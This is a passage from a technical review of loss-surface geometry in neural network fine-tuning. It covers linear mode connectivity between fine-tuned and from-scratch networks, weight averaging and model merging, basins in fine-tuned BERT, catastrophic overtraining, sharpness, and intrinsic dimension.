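If the new task is to return −1, the solutions are pairs with opposite signs, such as (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The line that gradient flow can't cross is now w₁ = w₂, which passes through (1, 1). Fine-tuning from (1.001, 1) leads almost exactly to (1, −1), fine-tuning from (0.999, 1) leads to (−1, 1), and the barrier between the two is 1. The same weights are stable on the old task and extremely unstable on this one, so whether a pre-trained network is stable depends on the task it is fine-tuned on.

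### Two runs from each kind of start

Neyshabur and colleagues compared pre-trained and random starting weights in a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation. They pre-trained it on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on four tasks, each with 50,000 training images. One task was to detect five conditions in chest X-rays from CheXpert. The other three used DomainNet's photographs (the "real" images), clip art and quick sketches of the same 345 kinds of object.

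Pre-training sped up training and improved final performance on all four tasks. On clip art, the fine-tuned network classified 74.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 57.9% for the network trained from scratch.

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* found no barrier between two fine-tuned networks, and some networks on the line between them did slightly better than either of the two. There was a clear barrier between two networks trained from scratch. On the DomainNet tasks, the barrier was slightly smaller when both runs started from the same random weights, but it was still large. Frankle and colleagues also found a barrier when they branched networks at step 0.

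On DomainNet, each fine-tuning run went through the data 100 times in batches of 32. This is about 156,000 steps, more than twice as many as ResNet-20 took in the branching experiments, so short runs do not explain the lack of a barrier.

A difference in learning rate is a more serious alternative explanation. Neyshabur and colleagues tried two rates, and 0.02 generally worked better for the pre-trained networks and 0.1 for the randomly initialised ones. Fine-tuning on the X-rays failed to converge at 0.1. Larger learning rates tend to produce barriers, so they could explain part of the contrast. For the X-rays, though, Neyshabur and colleagues plotted the from-scratch runs at both rates, and the barriers looked largely the same.

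The X-ray runs also overfitted, so Neyshabur and colleagues compared each run's best checkpoint with its last. Networks trained from scratch had a small barrier even between these two checkpoints of a single run, while fine-tuned networks had none.

The new output layer probably has little effect on linear mode connectivity. If the features below it stay fixed, cross-entropy is convex in the output layer's weights, so two different random output layers can't cause a barrier by themselves. A barrier would have to come from changes in the layers below.

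### Distances between solutions

The table gives the distances between the weights of the trained networks.

| Task | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks from scratch | Fine-tuned network and its pre-trained start | Network from scratch and the pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 | 797 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 | 812 |
| Quick sketches | 219 | 777 | 195 | 785 |
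| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 | 598 |

On the three DomainNet tasks, fine-tuned networks end up about a quarter as far apart as networks trained from scratch. On the X-rays, the distances are much closer, at 200 for fine-tuned networks and 255 for networks trained from scratch, yet only the networks trained from scratch have a loss barrier between them. Closeness alone therefore can't explain why the loss is flat along the line between fine-tuned networks.

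The X-ray networks trained from scratch may be close together because their weights moved so little during training. On a separate measure of distance from the starting weights, they moved less than a fifth as far as the networks trained from scratch on DomainNet. They also moved less far than the fine-tuned X-ray networks (4,174 against 4,984).

On photographs, each fine-tuned network ends about 165 from the pre-trained weights, and the two end 193 apart. If both travelled equally far, the angle between their directions is about 72 degrees. Two unrelated directions would be almost perpendicular, which would put the networks about 233 apart. So the two runs share part of their movement, presumably the part needed for the task, and the rest differs from run to run. The point halfway between the networks is closer to the pre-trained weights than either network, at a distance of about 133.

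### Features and mistakes

Neyshabur and colleagues also used centered kernel alignment to compare what the networks compute. It measures how similarly a layer in each network arranges the same set of images, regardless of the order of the neurons. It is 1 for identical arrangements and 0 for unrelated ones.

Two networks fine-tuned on X-rays had a similarity score of 0.67 in the first layer, while two trained from scratch scored 0.002. In the last block of layers, the scores were 0.16 and 0.04, only a fourfold gap. On clip art, the gap was about a hundredfold even in the last block. Neuron order doesn't affect the score, so the low scores suggest that networks trained from scratch differ in more than neuron order.

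On clip art, two fine-tuned networks agree on their mistakes slightly less often, relative to their accuracy, than two networks trained from scratch. When one fine-tuned network got an image wrong, the other got it right about 16% of the time, compared with about 13% for networks trained from scratch. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned networks make similar mistakes. There were 1,203 test images that exactly one of two fine-tuned networks classified correctly, compared with 1,631 for two networks trained from scratch. But networks trained from scratch make many more mistakes in total, so this difference is weaker evidence than it appears.

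### A formal definition of a basin

Neyshabur and colleagues defined a basin in measurable terms, as a convex set of weight settings with two associated numbers, ε and δ. The loss at a random point in the set may differ from the set's average loss by at most ε, on average. The loss must also rise at the edge. To check this, one picks two random points in the set and follows the line from one through the other to the edge. From there, adding random noise of length δ must raise the loss to at least 2ε above the set's average, and so must moving about δ further along the line.

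Two networks fine-tuned on photographs, with test error as the loss, gave ε = 0.0038 and δ = 49 around an average error of 21.1%. The error therefore varies by less than half a percentage point inside the basin. Once the line through the two networks leaves the basin, the error rises noticeably within a quarter of the distance between them. Pairs of networks trained from scratch did not share a basin at any reasonable ε.

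Neyshabur and colleagues measured these numbers along a single line through the two networks, extended past both until the error rose. One line isn't enough to establish that such a convex set exists. Yunis and colleagues came closer to testing this by evaluating random mixtures.

Neyshabur and colleagues also asked whether networks fine-tuned on different kinds of image share a basin. Because the DomainNet tasks have the same classes, a network fine-tuned on clip art can also classify photographs. Accuracy rose in the middle of the line between networks fine-tuned on different domains, and the researchers concluded that all the fine-tuned networks are in one basin.

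Their definition doesn't support that conclusion. A network fine-tuned on photographs should classify them much better than one fine-tuned on sketches, so the error on photographs can't be nearly constant between the two. In one test, they measured accuracy on photographs at points between a network fine-tuned on sketches and another fine-tuned on clip art, neither of which was fine-tuned on photographs. A rise in accuracy between two such networks is useful and means there is no barrier, but it doesn't show that they are in a region of low loss for photographs.

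### What pre-training provides besides features

The usual explanation for why fine-tuning works is that the network reuses features it learned in pre-training, such as detectors for edges and textures. To test this, Neyshabur and colleagues cut the new task's images into square blocks and shuffled them. Shuffling small blocks destroys shapes and textures but keeps every pixel value. The block size ranged from the whole image, which leaves it unshuffled, to single pixels, and in the most extreme case they also shuffled the colour channels separately.

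Accuracy fell for both pre-trained and randomly initialised networks as the blocks shrank. On photographs and clip art, the relative advantage of pre-trained weights also shrank, as expected if the networks reuse features. On quick sketches, which look least like ImageNet photographs, the advantage did not decline. Training speed, measured as average training accuracy over 100 epochs, stayed fairly stable for pre-trained networks but dropped sharply for randomly initialised ones.

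So pre-trained weights speed up training even on images where the learned features can't help. Luo and Shen found similar evidence with random labels, which a pre-trained GPT-2 memorised far better than a randomly initialised copy.

Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to "low-level statistics", meaning the distribution of pixel values, since shuffling preserves nothing else about the images. But shuffling also leaves the pre-trained weights unchanged, including their scale in each layer, which could also explain the benefit. They mention earlier work on medical images that had pointed to weight scale as a benefit that doesn't depend on features. Training from random weights with the same spread in each layer as the pre-trained ones would help separate the two explanations.

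Plested and Gedeon give a third explanation, that well-trained initial weights lead to a flatter loss surface, smaller gradients and steadier updates. This may hold for many image networks, but the GPT-2 comparison is a counterexample, because the pre-trained model started at a much steeper point and still trained faster. Plested and Gedeon also warn of negative transfer, where pre-training on poorly related data makes the final network worse.

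Feature reuse also varies between layers. On X-rays, the similarity between a fine-tuned network and the pre-trained network it started from fell from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last block, so the early layers kept much of their pre-trained features and the late ones changed most. On clip art, the similarity also fell through the early blocks but then rose to 0.50 in the last one, perhaps because the final features learned from photographs of objects also suit drawings of objects.

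Resetting single layers gives more consistent results. When Neyshabur and colleagues returned one layer of a trained network to its starting weights, performance generally dropped more for layers near the output than for layers near the input.

### Whether pre-training enters a basin

Neyshabur and colleagues tested when a pre-trained network becomes a good starting point by fine-tuning from checkpoints saved throughout the ImageNet run. The gain in training speed levelled off at about checkpoint 10. Final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept rising until about checkpoint 60, but on quick sketches it levelled off at about checkpoint 10. ImageNet accuracy jumped at epochs 30 and 60, when the learning rate dropped, yet the checkpoints just before and just after a drop were about equally good starting points.

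They interpret this as the network entering the basin of the converged model at some point in training. Earlier checkpoints lie outside that basin, and later ones add little benefit.

This goes beyond what the experiment measured. Checkpoint 10 and checkpoint 60 can't both mark the moment the network entered the basin, and accuracy plateaued at different times for different tasks. Accuracy is also a poor indicator of which basin a network is in, since networks on opposite sides of a barrier are often equally accurate. Better features would raise the final accuracy whether or not the basin changed.

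A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of each checkpoint with different SGD noise and measure the barrier between them. If the copies are linearly connected, that checkpoint determines the basin for the new task. Measuring the barrier between one of the copies and a network fine-tuned from the final checkpoint would then show whether both checkpoints lead to the same basin. An early checkpoint might reliably lead to a different one.

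Kwok and colleagues ran an experiment much like the first of these tests. They pre-trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for 75,000 steps, then fine-tuned them on the other dataset for 20,000 steps. As in their other experiments, they made one small change to one copy's weights and kept the noise identical. They started from a checkpoint at 0.24% of pre-training (about 180 steps) and from later ones.

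Fine-tuning from the earliest checkpoint was nearly as fragile as ordinary training from random weights. From both the final checkpoint and the one 30% of the way through pre-training, changes of up to 1% of the initial weight scale left barriers of 0.01 or less in training loss. In this setting, then, most of the gain in stability comes between 0.24% and 30% of pre-training, which supports the idea of an early change but doesn't show exactly when it happens.

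Transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was more stable than transfer in the other direction. The copies also ended closer together, about 40 apart compared with 60 to 70. Kwok and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-100 may be the better dataset for pre-training. Another possibility is that CIFAR-10 is easier to fine-tune on, since it has 10 classes instead of 100. Reversing the direction changes both datasets at once, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

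The closest match to the proposed test comes from language models. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) describes retraining the language model RoBERTa from scratch and fine-tuning from a series of its checkpoints. Performance along the straight line between fine-tuned models improved with more pre-training, and from about 6,250 steps onwards there was no drop along the line. If image networks behave similarly, much of the later rise in accuracy that Neyshabur and colleagues observed came after the basin had settled.

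More pre-training doesn't always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned four vision transformers on CIFAR-100. All four had trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and one had then trained further on the standard ImageNet. This last model had the largest barriers, about ten times those of the model with the same design but no extra stage. They take this as evidence that extended pre-training reduces stability. But the extra stage used different data and an unknown learning-rate schedule, so its length may not be the cause.

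### How far the shared basin extends

Later papers sometimes state the 2020 result more strongly than the evidence supports. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) presents as a theorem the claim that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint stay in its basin, even with different tasks or settings, and derives linear connectivity from that claim. The 2020 result was observed with one network design, one pre-training dataset and four tasks.

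*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports exceptions in image classifiers trained on data with an artificial cue that helps to predict the label. Fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate kept the network linearly connected to a solution for the data with the cue. A barrier appeared between the network before and after fine-tuning when the learning rate was large or the cue matched the label perfectly.

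The networks on the two sides of such a barrier also worked differently. The cue influenced the pre-trained networks but not those fine-tuned at a large learning rate. A simple curved path of low loss could still join the two. For language models, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that fine-tuning a single pre-trained model can lead to a small set of basins.

### Averaging fine-tuned models

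If the loss is flat along the line between two fine-tuned networks, averaging their weights gives a working network. Practitioners often fine-tune the same model many times with different settings and keep only the version that does best on held-out data. *Model soups* (2022) showed that averaging the weights of several versions often gives a better model than picking the best one. The averaged network takes no more computation to run than a single model, whereas an ensemble, which averages the models' predictions, has to run all of them.

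A simple model explains the gain. Suppose the loss around the best solution is a bowl with curvature λ, and each run ends at a distance b + e from the bottom. The error b is the same in every run, and e is random, with mean zero and variance σ². The expected extra loss of one network is ½λ(b² + σ²), and for the average of n networks it is

½λ(b² + σ²/n)

With b² = 1 and σ² = 3, averaging four networks reduces the extra loss by 56%. Averaging reduces only the error that differs between runs, so it does little if every run makes the same mistake. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) describes a 2022 analysis of real networks, DiWA, which likewise found that averaging works when variance makes up most of the error.

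The calculation depends on the bowl. If the networks are on opposite sides of a barrier, averaging can ruin both.

According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), averaging can fail in this way when the models were fine-tuned with very different learning rates or regularisation. The survey cites the 2020 branching experiments to support this, but both copies in those experiments trained with the same settings. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* provides more direct evidence by linking barriers to large learning rates.

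### Merging models from different tasks

Averaging can also combine models fine-tuned for different tasks, which practitioners call merging. The usual method subtracts the pre-trained weights from each model's fine-tuned weights to get a task vector, then scales the task vectors and adds them to the pre-trained weights. This should give a model with several skills. Crisostomi (2026) estimates in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* that merging produced roughly 30% of the models on a public leaderboard of open language models.

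Crisostomi explains why this can work by comparing task vectors with gradients. Suppose g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two tasks' losses at the pre-trained weights, and H₁ and H₂ are the Hessians. One full-batch step on each task gives the task vectors −ηg₁ and −ηg₂. Their sum is exactly one step on the combined loss. After two steps, the sum of the task vectors differs from two steps of joint training by about

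η²(H₁g₂ + H₂g₁)

The term H₁g₂ describes how a step on task 2 changes the gradient of task 1. Separate training leaves this term out because each model's gradients are computed without the other's updates. Merging should therefore work best after short fine-tuning with small steps in directions of low curvature, and the approximation gets worse as training continues.

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* describes a 2025 study by Horoi and colleagues in which overtrained models merged worse. The study covered CLIP, which matches images to text, and the language model T5. The overtrained models had memorised difficult examples, and merging discarded what they had memorised. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* itself examines larger language models, where the effect of longer training depended on the merging method.

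Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, looked for measurements that predict a successful merge. They fine-tuned CLIP vision transformers on 20 image classification tasks, merged all 190 pairs with five methods, and computed 28 measures of similarity between the models in each pair. A weighted sum of these measures predicted the merged models' accuracy fairly well on tasks not used to choose the sum's weights, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.70. The most useful measures varied with the merging method, and two methods shared on average 64% of their top five. The same measure could predict a better merge under one method and a worse merge under another. Measures of how well the two models' gradients agree were the most consistent predictors, which fits the comparison between task vectors and gradients.

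They concluded that success depends on the partner and the method as well as on the model. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, had found nearly the opposite for language models. They taught a model with 3 billion weights hundreds of separate facts, each with its own small weight update, and merged every update with random sets of others. Updates survived better when the pre-trained model had already come close to the right answer, but their size had little effect. The updates that had survived every merge also survived with new partners, and the researchers took this to mean that mergeability depends mainly on the update itself.

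That last test is weak evidence because it covered only updates that had already survived every merge. The merge partner could make the difference for updates that survived some merges but not others. The two groups also used different kinds of model and mostly different merging methods, so both findings may be right in their own settings. It is plausible that familiar material has an advantage in general, since the pre-trained weights then need to change less in ways that matter.

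*To Align or Not To Align* (2026), a larger study of image models, suggests comparing two models' features before merging them. It covers 14 vision transformers from five kinds of pre-training, each fine-tuned on eight tasks, which gives 392 merged pairs. The paper measures how often two fine-tuned models give an image the same nearest neighbours, and argues that averaging is less likely to do damage when the models already agree on these neighbours. It also argues that more specialised pre-training leads to smaller and more consistent task vectors, so averaging moves the weights less far.

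A shared starting point doesn't keep models linearly connected indefinitely. *Task Vector Descent* (Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) found no pronounced barrier on the straight lines between a language model with 1.7 billion weights and any checkpoint from a long fine-tuning run on mathematics problems. It found severe barriers between the Qwen2.5 language models and the Qwen2.5-Coder models, which descend from them through much longer training on code.

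## Fine-tuned language models: several basins and excessive pre-training

Fine-tuned copies of a pre-trained image classifier usually end in the same basin, but copies of a pre-trained language model can end up separated by a barrier, even when they are fine-tuned with the same data and settings. For some language models, longer pre-training also makes the outcome of fine-tuning less stable or worse.

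### Groups of runs from one BERT model

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues studied the barriers in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They compared many fine-tuned copies of BERT, a Google language model that researchers often adapt to classify text, on three tasks:

- MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another (100 runs)
- QQP, where it decides whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing (100 runs)
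- CoLA, where it decides whether an English sentence is acceptable (48 runs)

Within each task, the runs differed only in their random seed. The seed set the order of the training examples and, except on CoLA, the initial weights of the new output layer.

For each pair of runs, the researchers measured the loss at eleven points on the straight line between them, using 512 random examples. They then calculated the "convexity gap", which is the highest barrier between any two points on the line. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. There is no barrier between the two ends, because the loss never rises above 0.4. But the convexity gap is 0.1, because the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.3 between the second and fourth points.

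An algorithm then grouped the runs by their convexity gaps. It found two groups on MNLI and QQP, with larger gaps between the groups than within them. The paper plots the barriers without listing their heights, so it's hard to compare them with barriers in other studies.

The groups scored almost the same on ordinary test data, but they differed on data built to expose shortcuts. For example, "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not, although it uses the same main words. A model that answers "follows" whenever the words match gets every pair like the second wrong. The table gives each group's mean score on both kinds of test. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and the CoLA score is a correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones.

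| Task | Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (88 and 12 runs) | ordinary, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| | same words, different meaning, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | ordinary, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| | reordered words, F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA (47 runs and 1 run) | ordinary, correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| | sentences from other sources, correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

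The MNLI result is the clearest. The best of the 12 runs in the smaller group reached only about 16% on the word-overlap test. Even the larger group did worse than chance, so the basins don't separate models that understand the task from models that don't. On a related test, where the second sentence repeats a whole grammatical unit of the first, the larger group tended to do worse than the smaller one. The larger group's runs seem to have learned a shortcut based on grammar, while the smaller group's runs mostly ignored word order.

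The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. On QQP, the groups overlap on the reordered-word test and are easier to distinguish by their ordinary scores, so Juneja and colleagues concede that word order may not be the right description of the difference. On CoLA, the only outlier did better than the rest on unfamiliar sentences.

More training didn't bring the groups together. Across three stages of fine-tuning on QQP, runs near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, while runs near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre. The basins are separate only along straight lines, since a curved path of nearly constant MNLI loss joined a run in one group to a run in the other. Networks along that path did badly on the word-overlap test, so we can infer little about what a network has learned from a flat loss.

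### Whether reordering explains the groups

Juneja and colleagues applied the matching methods of Ainsworth and colleagues to the neurons within each attention head. The best order they found was the existing one, so reordering didn't remove the separation. Kwok and colleagues later got the same result for their own fine-tuned BERT models and vision transformers.

This check is weak by itself. Juneja and colleagues note that the search may have missed a better order. The search also ignored a transformer's other symmetries, and accounting for those can lower the barrier further, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025).

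The scores are better evidence than the barrier that the two MNLI groups compute different functions, because no symmetry can turn a network that scores 10% on the word-overlap test into one that scores 30%. The functions would still differ even if a better alignment removed the barrier.

It is less clear how common such groups are. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer with a slightly different objective. It formed no clear groups on MNLI and did much better on the word-overlap test, although the barriers between its runs were about as high as BERT's. Training only the output layer before fine-tuning the whole network greatly reduced the gaps between BERT runs. A random output layer initially sends arbitrary gradients into the layers below, which may partly explain why the runs separate.

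### Larger barriers after longer pre-training

If pre-training selects the basin, longer pre-training should make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues tested this on MultiBERT, a set of BERT models released with checkpoints from throughout pre-training. They fine-tuned pairs of copies of the checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps on five tasks, again making one small change to the weights of one copy in each pair.

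More pre-training did not consistently improve stability. On QNLI and RTE, which like MNLI test whether one text follows from another, the checkpoint at 2,000,000 steps had the largest barriers. But on all five tasks, fine-tuning from that checkpoint gave the best test accuracy. Across the three checkpoints, accuracy on QNLI rose from 84% to 89% to 91%, and accuracy on RTE was 64% at the first two and 66% at the third. More pre-training can therefore improve accuracy after fine-tuning while making the fine-tuned copies harder to average.

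They found the same trend in OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They took checkpoints after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), and fine-tuned each for 5,000 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Later checkpoints led to higher barriers. This extends the finding to a model that generates text, though the results average only two runs per setting.

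The distance between two fine-tuned copies of BERT was also a poor guide to the barrier between them. Distance and barrier had risen together in ResNet-20, but in BERT they showed little or no correlation, with almost none on QNLI and CoLA. OLMo-1B on GSM8K showed a fairly clear relationship, so the lack of correlation isn't a general property of language models or transformers. Juneja and colleagues did find that larger distances went with larger convexity gaps among their BERT runs, and that the relationship was steeper within groups than between them. Their runs had different noise throughout fine-tuning, which may explain why the two studies of BERT disagree.

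### When more pre-training lowers the final score

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, measured how well a model performs after fine-tuning, rather than the barriers between copies. They instruction-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from many points in pre-training, choosing the learning rate separately for each.

Before fine-tuning, more pre-training always helped. After fine-tuning, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and up to 3% worse at following instructions. It performed at the level of the version pre-trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many. The researchers call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the drop is only two or three points.

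The effect depended on the task and the size of the model. With more pre-training, OLMo-1B fine-tuned to answer questions about images kept improving on those questions but got worse on some text benchmarks. OLMo-7B showed no decline with up to 3 trillion tokens, which may be too little text for a model of its size. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per weight, while OLMo-7B had seen only about 430 per weight. If the decline depends on this ratio, OLMo-7B would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point. Nobody has shown that it does, but some models are trained at ratios not far from OLMo-1B's. Llama-3-8B, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

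The public OLMo checkpoints all come from one run whose learning rate fell during training, so later checkpoints differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. To remove this confounder, Springer and colleagues pre-trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Every model finished with a learning rate of zero.

They added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights and measured how much worse each model predicted web text. The damage grew steadily with the amount of pre-training. At first the model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew, but later the sensitivity grew faster, so performance after the noise got better and then worse. With more noise, the decline began earlier in pre-training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each model helped in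 some cases, but a rate low enough to protect the old abilities was sometimes too low to learn the new task well.

### A theory of growing sensitivity

Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with a network that is the product of two weight matrices, W₁W₂, and learns to copy a fixed matrix. Earlier work had shown that such a network, starting from small weights, learns the matrix's patterns one at a time, from strongest to weakest.

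Each pattern behaves like the two-weight model with a target of σ, the pattern's strength, instead of 1. Before the network learns the pattern, both weights are near zero, so noise in one barely affects the output. Afterwards both weights are about √σ, so noise in either one changes the output. Each pattern the network learns therefore makes it more accurate but also more sensitive to noise in its weights.

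If the matrices are d × d and the noise in each weight has standard deviation γ, learning a pattern of strength σ changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

(2dγ² − σ)σ

The −σ² in this expression is the benefit of learning the pattern, and 2dγ²σ is the penalty from the extra noise. The table covers five patterns with d = 10 and γ = 0.2, in the ideal case where the network learns each pattern completely before the next and the bound is exact.

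| Strength of the pattern | Loss removed by learning it | Loss added through noise | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 2.4 | −6.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | −2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | +0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.2 | +0.14 |

Without noise, every pattern lowers the loss. With noise, learning only pays while σ is above 2dγ², here 0.8.

For fine-tuning, they assume that the new task uses the same patterns with different strengths. A pattern that the network didn't learn in pre-training stays at zero, and a learned one moves to its new strength. Suppose a pattern has strength 0.5 in the pre-training task and 1.5 in the new one. After fine-tuning, the pattern adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the pre-training loss if the network never learned it, and (1.5 − 0.5)² = 1 if it did. In this case it would have been better to stop pre-training before the network learned the pattern.

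With a new strength of 0.8, the loss after fine-tuning would be only 0.09, and learning the pattern would have been worthwhile. Without a penalty on moving the weights, the damage outweighs the gain only if the new strength is more than twice the old one. The paper's theorem that overtraining is inevitable therefore applies to fine-tuning tasks that differ enough from pre-training. Real fine-tuning can also teach a model things that pre-training did not, which the theory rules out.

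### Learning rate, sharpness and the switch to a new task

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the effect mainly to the falling learning rate. A lower learning rate raises the limit on sharpness at the edge of stability. They tested this on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Its developers held the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and then reduced it. The model's estimated sharpness stayed flat until the cut and then rose steeply. The loss of general ability in fine-tuning and the change in the model's internal representations both jumped at the same point.

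Most of the models Rofin and colleagues study have 1 to 3 billion weights, and finding the Hessian's eigenvalues at this size would take too much computation. They instead estimate sharpness by measuring how much a model's predictions change under random noise. They describe their evidence as correlational.

This may be compatible with the controlled experiments. They rule out the final learning rate as the cause of the greater sensitivity, because every model ended at a rate of zero and more text still meant more sensitivity. But they don't rule out the time spent at low rates. The learning rate fell gradually over the whole of each run, so a run on 128 billion tokens processed 32 times as much text at low rates as a run on 4 billion, which may have given the sharpness more time to rise.

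Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed the sharpness directly. They compared ordinary pre-training with an optimiser designed to find weights whose surroundings also have low loss, in models with 20 to 150 million weights. The pre-training loss should rise less during fine-tuning if its curvature is low in the direction the weights move.

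For a model with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pre-training loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pre-training and by 0.1 after pre-training that produced a flatter model, at the same loss on the code. The flatter model's advantage grew with the amount of pre-training. It also remained when the two models had equal pre-training loss, so the flatter model was not simply less trained. Higher peak learning rates also limited the rise in pre-training loss, as did reducing the learning rate over only the last 5% of training, although reducing it over the last 20% gave the best model before fine-tuning.

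Watts and colleagues then used the optimiser that seeks flatter minima to train OLMo-2-1B for a further 50 billion tokens, after the 4 trillion it had already been trained on. When fine-tuned on mathematics, the model lost 31% less general ability than one trained with the standard recipe. This is the best evidence that sharpness causes forgetting and doesn't just accompany it. Three of the researchers also worked on the 2025 paper, so the test isn't fully independent.

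The switch from one task to another matters as well. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with two instruction datasets and saw the same decline under ordinary fine-tuning. They then replaced the sudden change of task with a gradual one, minimising

(1 − α) × pre-training loss + α × fine-tuning loss

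with α rising from 0 to 1. Performance now held steady or improved with more pre-training, and the best single result on one dataset came from the last checkpoint. Mixing a constant share of pre-training text into fine-tuning also helped. The decline is real, since a separate group reproduced it, but it depends on how the fine-tuning is done and is not fixed by the pre-trained weights.

### Three explanations for the instability

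Task difficulty can't explain why barriers grow from one checkpoint to the next, because the task stays the same. It also doesn't explain the differences between tasks well. At the final checkpoint, Kwok and colleagues saw the largest barriers on RTE, where accuracy was only 66%, and on QNLI, where it was 91%. The kind of task may matter more. Juneja and colleagues suggest that local textures can be enough for an image classifier, while the meaning of a sentence depends on its whole structure, which allows for different shortcuts.

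Kwok and colleagues suspect overfitting to the pre-training data. This is plausible for MultiBERT, which was trained on its data about 100 times over. Their evidence is that the last checkpoint had lower accuracy on QNLI and RTE before any fine-tuning, at 44% and 47%. But a classifier's predictions are random when its output layer is untrained, and the loss of 0.70 is almost exactly that of random guessing (0.69). Overfitting is a less plausible explanation for large language models, since they typically see most of their text once, and OLMo-1B kept improving on benchmarks throughout pre-training.

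Sensitive weights explain the forgetting much better, because adding noise and flattening the surface both change it as predicted. They do not automatically explain the barriers, since forgetting can happen inside a single steep basin, where there are no barriers. A sharp starting point could still cause barriers indirectly, if steps too large for the curvature send the copies into different basins. Fine-tuning pairs of copies of the ordinary and flattened models from Watts and colleagues, and measuring the barrier between the copies in each pair, would test this.

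### Branching during pre-training

All these experiments branch a language model when fine-tuning begins or during it. No published study appears to have branched a model with a billion or more weights at a series of steps in pre-training, trained the copies to the end and measured the barriers between them. So we don't know when large language models become stable to SGD noise, or whether they do so as early as ResNet-20.

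The closest result is the one-row experiment of Speck and Shepard, which used much smaller GPT-2 models and a single step. *PolyPythias* (2025) has many more runs, with ten seeds for each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 to 410 million weights. Its training curves were highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers. But each seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the data, so no two runs share a checkpoint. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites these runs as a way to separate the effects of the training recipe from accidents of a single run, not to find when the outcome settles.

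Branching late in pre-training takes less compute than branching early, which requires almost a full training run for each copy. The public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo already provide the shared part of training. Starting at the end of pre-training and working backwards would at least put an upper limit on when these models become stable.

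## Searching at random around untrained and pre-trained weights

We can compare starting points with less compute than branching takes by changing the weights at random, or training along only a few random directions, and checking how often the result is good. Researchers have done this around both random and pre-trained weights, and good solutions are much easier to reach from pre-trained ones. However, some of the most striking results probably come from changes to the models' outputs and from voting, rather than from the shape of the loss surface.

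### Training along a few random directions

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, restricted training to a random slice of weight space. They drew random initial weights θ₀ and a random matrix P with d columns, kept both fixed, and wrote the network's weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Training adjusts only the d numbers in z. Each column of P is a random direction that mixes all the weights, so with d = 10 the network can move in only ten directions, however many weights it has. The intrinsic dimension of a problem is the smallest d at which this training finds a solution.

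Their first example has 1,000 weights. The first 100 must add up to 1, the next 100 to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which a solution can move and remain a solution. A random slice with fewer than ten dimensions almost certainly misses the set of solutions, and a slice with ten dimensions hits it, so the intrinsic dimension is 10.

Real networks never reach a loss of exactly zero, so Li and colleagues usually counted a network as a solution if it reached 90% of the performance of an ordinarily trained one.

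| Task and network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
| MNIST, convolutional LeNet | 44,426 | 290 | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 | 4.7% |
| MNIST with random labels, fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 | 20% |
| ImageNet, SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 | over 40% |

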